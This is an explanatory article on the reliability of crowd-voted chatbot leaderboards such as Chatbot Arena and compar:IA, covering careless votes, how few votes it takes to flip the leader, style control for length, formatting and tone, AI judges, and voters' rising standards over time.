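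To test this, Liu and colleagues altered some voters' records and checked whether the software could identify those voters. It did so with about 90% accuracy, and its rankings had only 30% as many inconsistencies as those from the usual methods. However, they used only voters with at least 50 votes. Only 42 of about 13,000 network addresses qualified, and these accounted for about 13% of the votes.

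The simulated random voters were also too easy to catch. When a voter had originally chosen A, the software changed the vote to a tie half the time and to a win for B the other half. The simulated voters therefore voted against their original preferences, which pushed θ below zero. A real random clicker would sometimes have chosen A, and so would have a θ close to zero.

A careful voter with unusual tastes can also have a low θ. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding voters with a high θ, but this would give people an incentive to vote with the crowd, much as output agreement does.

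Chiang and colleagues tried a different test, checking whether a person's votes are improbable given how others have voted on the same pairs of models. They picked 25 people who had entered gibberish or repeated themselves endlessly, for example by typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At a strict setting, the test caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user, while a looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. Some anomalous users escaped because they behaved normally part of the time. These were blatant cases, and a careless voter who asks sensible questions would be harder to spot.

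Zhao and colleagues point out that Arena's other safeguards, such as bot detection and daily vote limits, do little to separate careful voters from careless ones. Attention checks and written reasons for votes might work better, but they would require more effort from volunteers.

### How two votes changed the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, since trying every combination of votes would take far too long. They then removed the votes that contributed most and recalculated the ranking to confirm the result.

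Removing two votes (0.003%) from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing one vote swapped the models in tenth and eleventh place.

Both of the decisive votes were upsets, in which one of the GPT-4 models lost to a much weaker opponent. Upsets have a large effect because, in the Bradley-Terry calculation, each vote pulls on a model's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted win rate. A model rated 300 points above its opponent is predicted to win 85% of the time. A win therefore pulls its rating up by 0.15 units, while a loss pulls it down by 0.85, enough to cancel between five and six wins. A random click in such a battle produces an upset half the time.

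The two upsets may have been mistakes. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. But the winning answer to the second question suggested AI projects such as chatbots, and a student might have preferred those.

Removing a few votes can change the leader even when the results are accurate, as Huang and colleagues found when they applied their method to basketball.

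| Contest | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

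The NBA ranking was more fragile than four of the five chatbot rankings, even though basketball scores don't depend on careless votes. This is probably because the best teams are closely matched, as the two GPT-4 models were. When Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

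MT-bench was the most robust. Its judges were mostly graduate students, and its 80 questions were designed to distinguish between models. Huang and colleagues suggest that these features may explain its robustness, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so larger gaps between them could be the reason.

Losing votes at random is much less likely to change which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes 100 times, and the same model stayed on top in 77 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed on top 97% of the time. The two votes mattered because the researchers had searched for the most influential ones. Unlike careless voters, someone who plants votes can target a close race in a similar way.

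Ranks based on confidence intervals are harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes, or 0.05%, to change which models shared first place in these rankings. When two models' intervals overlap, their order is already unsettled, and the two-vote result gives no reason to distrust large gaps.

The method doesn't measure bias either. If 28% of voters always favoured one of two equal models, that model would lead by 100 points. Removing a few votes wouldn't change the order, so the ranking would look robust despite being badly biased. A fair ranking can also look fragile if its top models are nearly equal.

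### How well the crowd matches careful judges

Chiang and colleagues took the 73 to 83% agreement between voters and the Berkeley students as evidence that Arena's votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both of its opponents, so two people who usually chose it would often agree by chance.

Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and one student did so in 89.4%. If the student's and voters' choices were otherwise unrelated, both would choose GPT-4-Turbo in 72.6% of battles and Llama in 2%, so they would agree in 74.6%. They actually agreed slightly less often, in 72.8% of battles.

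| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | People compared | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and student 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and student 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two students | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and student 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and student 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two students | 79.4% | 75.6% |

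The chance figures hold only if every judgement named a winner, and with samples this small, differences of a few percentage points may not mean much. Even so, most of the agreement comes from GPT-4-Turbo's general superiority, so the comparison is weak evidence that individual votes were careful. The students also sometimes disagreed with each other, which Chiang and colleagues attribute mostly to questions that had no single right answer.

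The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many votes were careless. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 88% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the voters. If random clicks caused the whole difference, they would make up 18% of the votes, according to the formula for random votes. The same calculation for GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 27%. Each estimate has a margin of error of well over ten percentage points, and some of the difference may come from voters who read the answers but missed a factual error. Still, the estimates suggest that the 10% in Zhao and colleagues' simulation was not unreasonably high for the early site.

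A more recent paper, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared the preferences of people and three language models. The models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80%. The models may share habits that people lack, so the gap doesn't mean that the people were careless. All three models favoured whichever answer came second, although the order was random, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

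Chen and colleagues provide a check on whether voters' attention changed over time. If voters had become more careless, the stronger model's share of decisive votes between unchanged models would have drifted towards 50%. Instead, it showed no trend from January to August 2024. The 95% confidence interval allows for a fall of up to 1.9 percentage points. From a share of about 66.5%, a fall that large would mean the proportion of attentive votes had dropped by about 12%. Larger declines are unlikely, but any constant level of carelessness, even a high one, would also have produced no trend.

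## Length, formatting and tone

A voter comparing two explanations of a tax rule may not know which is right, but can quickly see that one is longer and has headings and a confident tone. Voters who lack time or knowledge are likely to rely on such cues to make a good-enough choice.

Voters may also have good reasons to prefer these answers. A longer explanation may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and headings make the exception easier to find. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they read, although the participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between chatbots. Still, if formatting makes an answer easier to use, voting for that answer is not a mistake.

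Both accounts fit the votes on Showdown, which interrupts ordinary chats to ask for a blind comparison. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Lack of schooling can't be the reason, since 89% of Showdown's users had a college degree.

Showdown's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But some of the slow answers were probably better, since models that reason for longer before answering also load more slowly, and the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts.

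### How style control works

In August 2024, many people thought Claude should rank higher on Chatbot Arena and wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did so well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) responded with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to winning and removes that contribution from the ratings.

The method grew out of a correction for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model chooses between two chatbots' answers. That judge strongly preferred longer answers, so AlpacaEval's developers added a term for length to the regression that produces its scores. LMSYS did the same for human votes and added terms for headings, bold text and lists:

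P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature counts. The γ values are the same for every model, and the software estimates them and the strengths together from the votes. If every γ were zero, this would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

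For each feature, z starts as a relative difference:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20 / 60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The same 20 tokens count 17 times as much for the short answers because a reader would hardly notice them in the long ones. The software then rescales each feature so that its standard deviation is one. AlpacaEval's version instead uses the raw difference in length and passes it through a curve that flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one.

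The calculation can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some battles and shorter ones in others. If models generally win more often when their answer is longer, γ for length is positive. A model that writes the longer answer in nearly every battle then loses the rating points that the extra length would be expected to bring.

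In the 2024 votes, being one standard deviation longer than the rival answer was worth 43 rating points. Lists were worth 5, headings 4 and bold text 3. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, lists rose to 19, headings to 8 and bold text to 10. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so when length is left out, some of its effect shows up in the figures for formatting.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
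|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the correction, three models that had shared sixth place ranked as far apart as fourth and eighteenth. Length has the largest effect on average, but the correction for each model also depends on how it writes. Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the formatting control and only two from the length control.

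Rankings on Showdown depend just as much on the choice of controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first until Scale AI controlled for length, which moved it to fourth. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and controlling for formatting alone lifted it from ninth to fifth. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time together put it back in ninth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had also led HUMAINE's paid panel and the July 2025 sample of Arena's ranking. If people in general favour long answers, a representative panel would favour them just as the volunteers do, so agreement between the two groups can't rule out that preference as a cause.

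Style control has since become part of Arena's normal calculation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search ranking in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. This exception implies style control was by then the default for ordinary chat. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

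The same method can correct for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles partway through. In these battles, visitors favoured the left-hand answer and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. The ranking formula now has a term for each bias.

### Cheerfulness, emoji and confidence

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to tone. An AI model sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. The researchers then added these classes and the number of emoji to the style-control formula.

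Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 100 rating points, but much of that gap may come from differences in model quality. If the newest and strongest models are also the most cheerful, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone.

The estimates that account for the models are smaller. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Neutral and negative tones had coefficients of −0.026 and −0.043, and emoji made almost no difference. Even so, the adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, both expressive in style, and raised Claude 3.7, which was plainer.

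Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them and were pleased when it did. It also concludes that voters prefer emotional expression to dry, factual replies.

The published examples call for caution about that conclusion. The sample "negative" answer starts by correcting the user's wording of a riddle about Sally and her three brothers, then says that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected this answer may have disliked its tone or noticed the mistake. The sample "very negative" answer says bluntly, and correctly, that nobody has ever carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The labels therefore mix rudeness with plain disagreement, and tone can be correlated with correctness.

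None of the five classes measures how certain an answer sounds. Confidence could matter more than cheerfulness, because it may stop voters from noticing mistakes. In 2024, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that raters were less likely to spot factual errors in assertively worded answers.

Suppose a cautious model and a confident model each make a serious error in 20% of their answers, but voters notice 50% of the cautious model's errors and only 30% of the confident model's. If voters notice an error in only one of the two answers, they vote for the other. Otherwise, they split evenly. The confident model would win 52% of the battles and lead by 14 rating points, despite being wrong just as often. Arena's published style controls would not remove this lead unless confidence correlated with length, formatting or a cheerful tone.

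### Bold text and vocabulary on compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues measured more features of style than Arena had, using 137,113 decisive votes on 116 models from the French state's arena. Because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, they reconstructed the text that each voter had seen at the time. They then fitted statistical models with each of the five formatting features alone, with all five together, and with length and measures of language added.

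The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
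| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The figure for bold text falls from about 30 rating points to about 18 once the calculation includes length and language. The last column covers only 127,092 battles because some answers lacked a usable measure of language. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, since the figure for bold text in those same battles was +20.4% before the researchers added the extra features.

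These percentages already account for the strength of each model. Without that adjustment, the final figure for bold text would have been 29% instead of 11%, because models that used a lot of bold text also tended to win.

Length looks much less important here than in Arena's data, where it had by far the largest effect. This may be partly because the researchers measured the absolute difference in tokens, so 100 extra tokens counted the same whether the rival answer had 50 or 1,000. Yet length mattered far more when the answers were short. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning in battles with below-average lengths and 6% higher odds in the rest. Arena's measure captures this pattern better because it is relative.

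The calculation also included the ratio of different words to total words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so its effect is hard to separate from that of length. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting either figure by itself.

Their preferred measure of vocabulary avoids the problem. It is the average share of distinct words across every run of 50 words in an answer, so a run with 40 distinct words scores 0.8. This average was almost unrelated to the length of the answer, but it had the strongest positive link with winning of any feature. The link remained when the researchers ignored common words such as articles and prepositions (+11.7%), and when they ignored capitalised words to exclude names (+13.3%). A varied vocabulary may still be a sign of something else, such as an answer that is more specific to the question.

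Nobody can tell at a glance how varied an answer's vocabulary is, so it's hard to see why this measure would have predicted voters' choices so well if they had considered only how the answers looked. The finding is some evidence that many voters on compar:IA read at least part of the answers they judged.

Bold text was less strongly linked to winning in longer conversations. In the full calculation, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after one message but only 3.1% after several, while the figure for vocabulary fell slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold text may matter less once voters have seen how each model handles a follow-up question. But voters choose whether to continue, and those who do may be more patient readers from the start.

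### What happened to the ranking

Controlling for formatting alone left compar:IA's ratings broadly the same, with a correlation of 0.985 between the old and new ones. But many models had nearly equal ratings, so small changes in rating moved them many places. Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Also controlling for length and language moved 36 of the 116 models ten or more places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places and GPT-5.3 gained 43.

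Compar:IA's website adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default, but visitors can switch the adjustment off. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched it off in July 2026, GPT-5.3 fell from 1st place to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 rose from 28th to 2nd.

Many readers will find the adjusted order more believable, but only because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be strong. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking with benchmarks from outside the arena that don't use votes. If style control removes a bias and leaves the substance, the adjusted rankings should agree better with the benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlations.

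| Benchmark | Models in common | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (general ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
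| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven benchmarks. Chance could explain the difference on any one of them. On the Epoch index, for example, the 95% interval for the change in agreement runs from a loss of 0.079 to a gain of 0.054. The seven results also aren't independent, because the same models appear in several benchmarks and a model that is good at one tends to be good at others. Chance would therefore produce seven declines more often than the 1 time in 128 expected if the results were independent.

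The comparison therefore doesn't support the belief that style control makes rankings better measures of ability, but it doesn't show that style control makes them worse either. It also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the most interesting cases, because they had no score on the Epoch index. Without those scores, the index can't show whether their large moves were corrections or errors.

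Benchmarks are an imperfect way to judge these rankings in any case. GPQA Diamond asks difficult science questions and checks the answers, so it gives a model no credit for clear explanations, which voters may reasonably care about. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that the formatting adjustment brought compar:IA's ranking slightly closer to each of four versions of Arena's ranking, but those differences were also within the range of chance.

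### Why vote records can't separate bias from quality

Style control is difficult because an answer can be long due to padding or because it contains more substance. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and can also make it more accurate.

Suppose two models, C and D, each write answers that are either complete and 600 tokens long or incomplete and 400 tokens long. C's answers are complete 70% of the time and D's are complete 30% of the time. When one answer is complete and the other isn't, 70% of voters choose the complete one. Otherwise, voters split evenly. C then wins 58% of all battles and leads D by 56 rating points.

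Now suppose that the voters don't notice whether an answer is complete, and 70% of them simply choose the longer one. The vote record would look the same. In both cases, style control would attribute C's whole advantage to length and rate the two models as equal. That correction would be fair if voters chose by length, but it would erase a lead that C had earned if they chose by completeness.

More votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because every battle has the same expected result in both. An analyst could add completeness to the formula, but someone would first have to judge how complete each answer is. The analyst would then have to consider other qualities, such as accuracy or relevance.

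Some of compar:IA's results suggest that voters like formatting partly because it is useful. Code blocks raised a response's odds of winning by 13% when people asked for code and lowered them by 6% when people asked for a piece of writing. Bold text helped with explanations and summaries but had no detectable benefit in translations, where it has no obvious purpose. Voters who rewarded markup by reflex would probably have done so more evenly across tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because the keyword sorting behind them was rough.

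The models that used the most formatting tended to have the highest ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Controlling for style reduced the correlation only to 0.46. Good models may format more because their makers trained them to write clearly, or models may get high ratings because they format more. Since the ratings come from the same votes, the correlation is compatible with either explanation.

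An experiment could settle whether bold text affects votes. In each battle, the site would pick one of the two answers at random and remove its bold type. Because the choice is random, the altered answers would otherwise be as good as the others on average, so they would win half of the decisive votes if bold type had no effect. If bold type raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, the unaltered answers would win 52.6%. About 2,900 decisive votes, a tiny fraction of what Arena collects, would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

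Even this experiment would show only that bold type changes votes, not whether voters are wrong to respond to it. To test that, the site could also ask some voters a question about the content of the answers. If bold type helped them find the right information, they would have a good reason to prefer it.

Length and tone are harder to vary, because changing them means changing the words. A researcher could pad an answer with repetition and check whether it wins more often, but this would test only one kind of length. Kirk and colleagues' 50-word limit avoided the problem, but it kept the models from giving detailed answers that people might have wanted.

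LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but its successor's study of tone the following year was again observational. In 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues still called for an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed. They recommend that arenas publish the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side until such results are available. If a model has the same rank in both, the features in the adjustment formula don't explain its position. If the two ranks differ by 40 places, a buyer would do well to read some of the model's answers before relying on either.

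### How AI judges differ from voters

Language models also judge chatbot answers, at much lower cost than people, and they have stylistic preferences too. AlpacaEval corrected for length because it treated its judge's preference for long answers as a fault. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong approach if the aim is to predict people's preferences, because people may also prefer long answers.

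They describe the difference between the two kinds of judge with an equation:

AI judge's score = β × human score + γ × x

The human score is how strongly people would prefer one answer, including any effect of style on that preference. The feature x could be length, sentiment or the amount of formatting, and γ measures how much more or less the AI judge responds to it than people do. If γ is zero for length, the AI judge may still favour long answers, but only as much as people do.

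Nobody can observe the human score directly, so Maia Polo and colleagues convert the probabilities that the AI judge assigns to each verdict into a score, then use a set of human votes on the same answers to estimate β and γ. They tested the method on six AI judges, using a benchmark and votes from Chatbot Arena. The judges differed systematically from humans, and correcting for these differences improved their predictions of people's choices.

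Suppose a longer answer gains 0.25 on this scale with people and 0.40 with an AI judge, and the two agree about everything else. The judge then favors the longer answer by 0.15 more than people do. If a developer removes the judge's entire preference for length, it will favor the longer answer by 0.25 less than people do, which is a larger disagreement than before. Removing only the excess 0.15 would make the judge match people.

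That solution makes the AI judge imitate the voters more closely, including their mistakes. If people favour long answers because they can't tell which answer is right, the corrected AI judge will favour them to the same degree.

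## How voters' standards rise over time

Style control treats voters' habits as constant over the period the votes cover. But an answer that satisfied people in 2023 may disappoint them a year later, once they have used better chatbots. Ratings alone can't reveal this change, because people also vote more harshly when a model gets worse.

Models do sometimes get worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version.

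In a 2026 study of the public Arena log, Chen and colleagues tested whether voters change as well by looking only at frozen pairs, in which both models were fixed versions. They analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 such pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Of the 106 models involved, 33 were dated versions that the vendor promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613. The other 73 had open weights, meaning their developers had published the finished model as a fixed file. They excluded 23 names, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, that can refer to different models from month to month.

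### What a rising standard would do to votes

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees two answers whose quality seems to be q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter clicks "both are bad" if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose the answers seem worth 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 votes for A. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking A the better of the two. "Both are bad" is therefore an absolute verdict, which depends on a standard in the voter's head, whereas a decisive vote is a relative one.

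Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed, gives a reason for the threshold to rise. It holds that people judge things against a reference level that their own experience has set. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a paper on satisfaction with pay, puts the theory in a formula:

J = k × (S − S̄)

Here J is the judgement, S is the thing being judged, S̄ is the average of what the person has seen before, and k is a constant that fits the result to the rating scale. An answer worth 6 is above average for someone used to fives but below average for someone used to sevens.

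Voters' standards could also rise as bad answers become rarer. In an experiment reported in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people who saw fewer clear symptoms began to count milder ones as illness, although the effect was small. Arena voters who see fewer terrible answers might start calling mediocre ones bad. But rarity can also make people slower to apply a label, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that which effect occurs can depend on whether people learn if their judgements were correct.

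### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The share of "both are bad" votes would also rise if the site simply showed weaker models more often. Voters rejected both answers in 23.2% of battles between open-weight models, but in only 13.0% of those between dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, known as a fixed effect:

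Y = α_pair + β × months + γ × prompt features + error

Y is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 for any other vote. The main estimate leaves out the prompt features. α_pair accounts for everything constant about the two models, so β measures only how votes on the same pair change from month to month.

The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 2.1), and the average share is 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the share rose in all of them. Their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. One pair was gpt-4-0613 and Claude 2.0, which were among the strongest models available in 2023.

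The monthly figure is a less certain guide to longer periods. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the trend comes from many short, overlapping records. At 1.71 points a month, the share would rise by about 21 points in a year. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, it rose by 1.10 points a month, which would be about 13 points in a year. Those pairs were mostly older open-weight models, so they may not be typical either.

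Meanwhile, the average rating of the models in each month's battles rose by 245 points over the period. The share of "both are bad" votes across all battles ended almost where it had started, because voters became harsher as answers improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Why the order held up

The extra rejections came from battles that would once have had a winner. Decisive votes on frozen pairs fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties hardly changed. But when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often as before. Its share of decisive votes had an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month in 2024.

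The results were less stable earlier. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed four to six points below that level. The site had few votes and few models in those months, so this may reflect a handful of unusual pairs, but the evidence that relative verdicts are stable covers only 2024.

Even a flat trend could hide changes that offset each other. Suppose voters pick the stronger model 60% of the time when both answers are poor and 70% of the time when both are good. With 50 battles of each kind, the stronger model wins 65%. If voters then reject both answers in 20 of the poor battles, it wins 66% of the rest, although voters haven't become better at telling the models apart. A small loss of attention could cancel that gain and keep the trend flat.

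Rising standards can also affect the ratings through "both are bad" votes. One rule, which Chen and colleagues also use, counts each of these votes as half a win for each model. Under this rule, a model that wins 66.5% of decisive votes against an older rival, with 19% of battles tied, leads by 76 rating points if voters reject both answers in 15.5% of battles, but by 67 if they reject both in 23.3%. If two newcomers were equally good, the one that met the rival later, when voters rejected more answers, would seem nine points weaker. Fitting the ratings to decisive votes alone avoids this effect. In the Arena data the choice made little difference overall, since ratings with and without the undecided votes had a correlation of 0.999.

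### Returning voters and newcomers

Verdicts could become harsher on average even if no voter did, for example if enthusiasts arrived first and sceptics later. To check for this, Chen and colleagues examined how the same voters' verdicts changed over time. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In the much smaller set of cases where an identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later, it rose by 2.30, with a margin of error of about 1.3.

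Practice on the site explains only part of this. The rise fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points after accounting for how many times each identifier had already voted. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. On their first recorded vote, people who came in August 2024 were 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people who came in May 2023 and judged the same pair. The later newcomers may have formed their standards by using ChatGPT or other assistants before they saw Arena, though they may also have been different kinds of people.

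Because the identifiers are based on network addresses, successive students at a university may be counted as one returning voter, and an experienced voter with a new internet connection may be counted as a newcomer.

Voters didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. The rating of the better model in a voter's previous battle was almost unrelated to their next verdict, and when voters were compared with themselves, their verdicts were slightly milder after a strong model. This fits a reference level that averages many experiences, so that one more battle hardly moves it, but it also fits some other gradual change over the same months. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of time.

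### Checks on prompts, serving and the website

Chen and colleagues tested three other explanations: that people had started asking harder questions, that companies had changed how they ran supposedly fixed models, and that changes to the website had altered how people voted.

| Votes or method | Rise in "both are bad", percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
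| Easy English prompts, one message only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

Harder prompts probably don't explain the whole rise, because it also appeared on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. But the log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. The closest substitute was a group of prompts marked as common in the log, which showed a rise of 1.61 points with a margin of error of almost 1.9. The measured features of prompts and conversations explain only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so unmeasured features could have a large effect.

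The check on how companies serve their models is more troubling, because a company can run an unchanged model with new hidden instructions or a new length limit, and either may alter its answers. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers examined passed their test for stable answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights are fixed, grew by 5.9% a month, while those from a January 2024 preview of GPT-4 shrank by 4.0%. Visitors may have been asking for different things, or the models may have changed under the same names. Verdicts on the eight stable models still became harsher, by 1.16 points a month, but that estimate rests on about 42,000 votes, or 3% of the total.

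Changes to the voting page don't explain the rise either, although the size of the estimate depends heavily on how finely one divides the period. Based on these checks, rising voter standards are the best explanation for the direction of the trend, but its exact speed is uncertain.

These results can't show what changed in the voters. People may have raised their threshold, or they may have read more closely and noticed flaws they used to miss. Closer reading ought to help voters pick the stronger model more often, but they didn't do so in 2024, which slightly favours the explanation that their threshold rose. Showing voters answers with planted errors could be a better test. Closer readers would catch more of the errors, while people with higher thresholds would also reject more answers without errors.

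### The same pattern in synthetic speech

Researchers who study computer-generated voices have an advantage over arenas because they can play the same recording to new listeners years later. Listeners usually rate each clip from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate voices from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones. The old voices scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) report in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* that the old voices stayed in the same order, although a clear difference between two of them disappeared.

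Cooper and Yamagishi then showed that a voice can score lower simply because listeners hear it alongside better ones. They began with ratings of 187 systems, including some natural human speech, and played recordings from only the best 11 to new listeners. In the original test, nobody had given any of those 11 the lowest mark. In the new test, many listeners did, and one system's score fell by 1.28 points. People seem to use the full scale for whatever range of quality they hear. This happened within a single session, faster than the process on Arena, but both make an absolute score depend on the competition.

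Over a shorter period, scores can hold steady. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 of Google's listening tests within about a year and found no decline. Results from the first and second runs correlated more strongly for direct comparisons of two voices (0.98) than for differences between separate ratings (0.84).

Standards don't always rise. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites an online labour market where average ratings went from below 4 stars to about 4.8 in nine years. Buyers there may fear retaliation from the people they rate, and it has become normal to give a top mark for an average experience. Arena voters don't have that reason to be generous, because an anonymous chatbot can't retaliate.

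Relative verdicts aren't completely immune to drift either. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* describes a model, based on Helson's work, in which people who judge two stimuli in succession compare the second with a blend of the first and their reference level. Arena voters can look back and forth between two answers, which should weaken this effect. Voters' tastes can also change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking chatbots lost some of their appeal over repeated sessions, while people's view of their helpfulness stayed stable. If arena voters tired of a friendly manner in the same way, friendly models would lose votes to plain ones, and the rankings would change.

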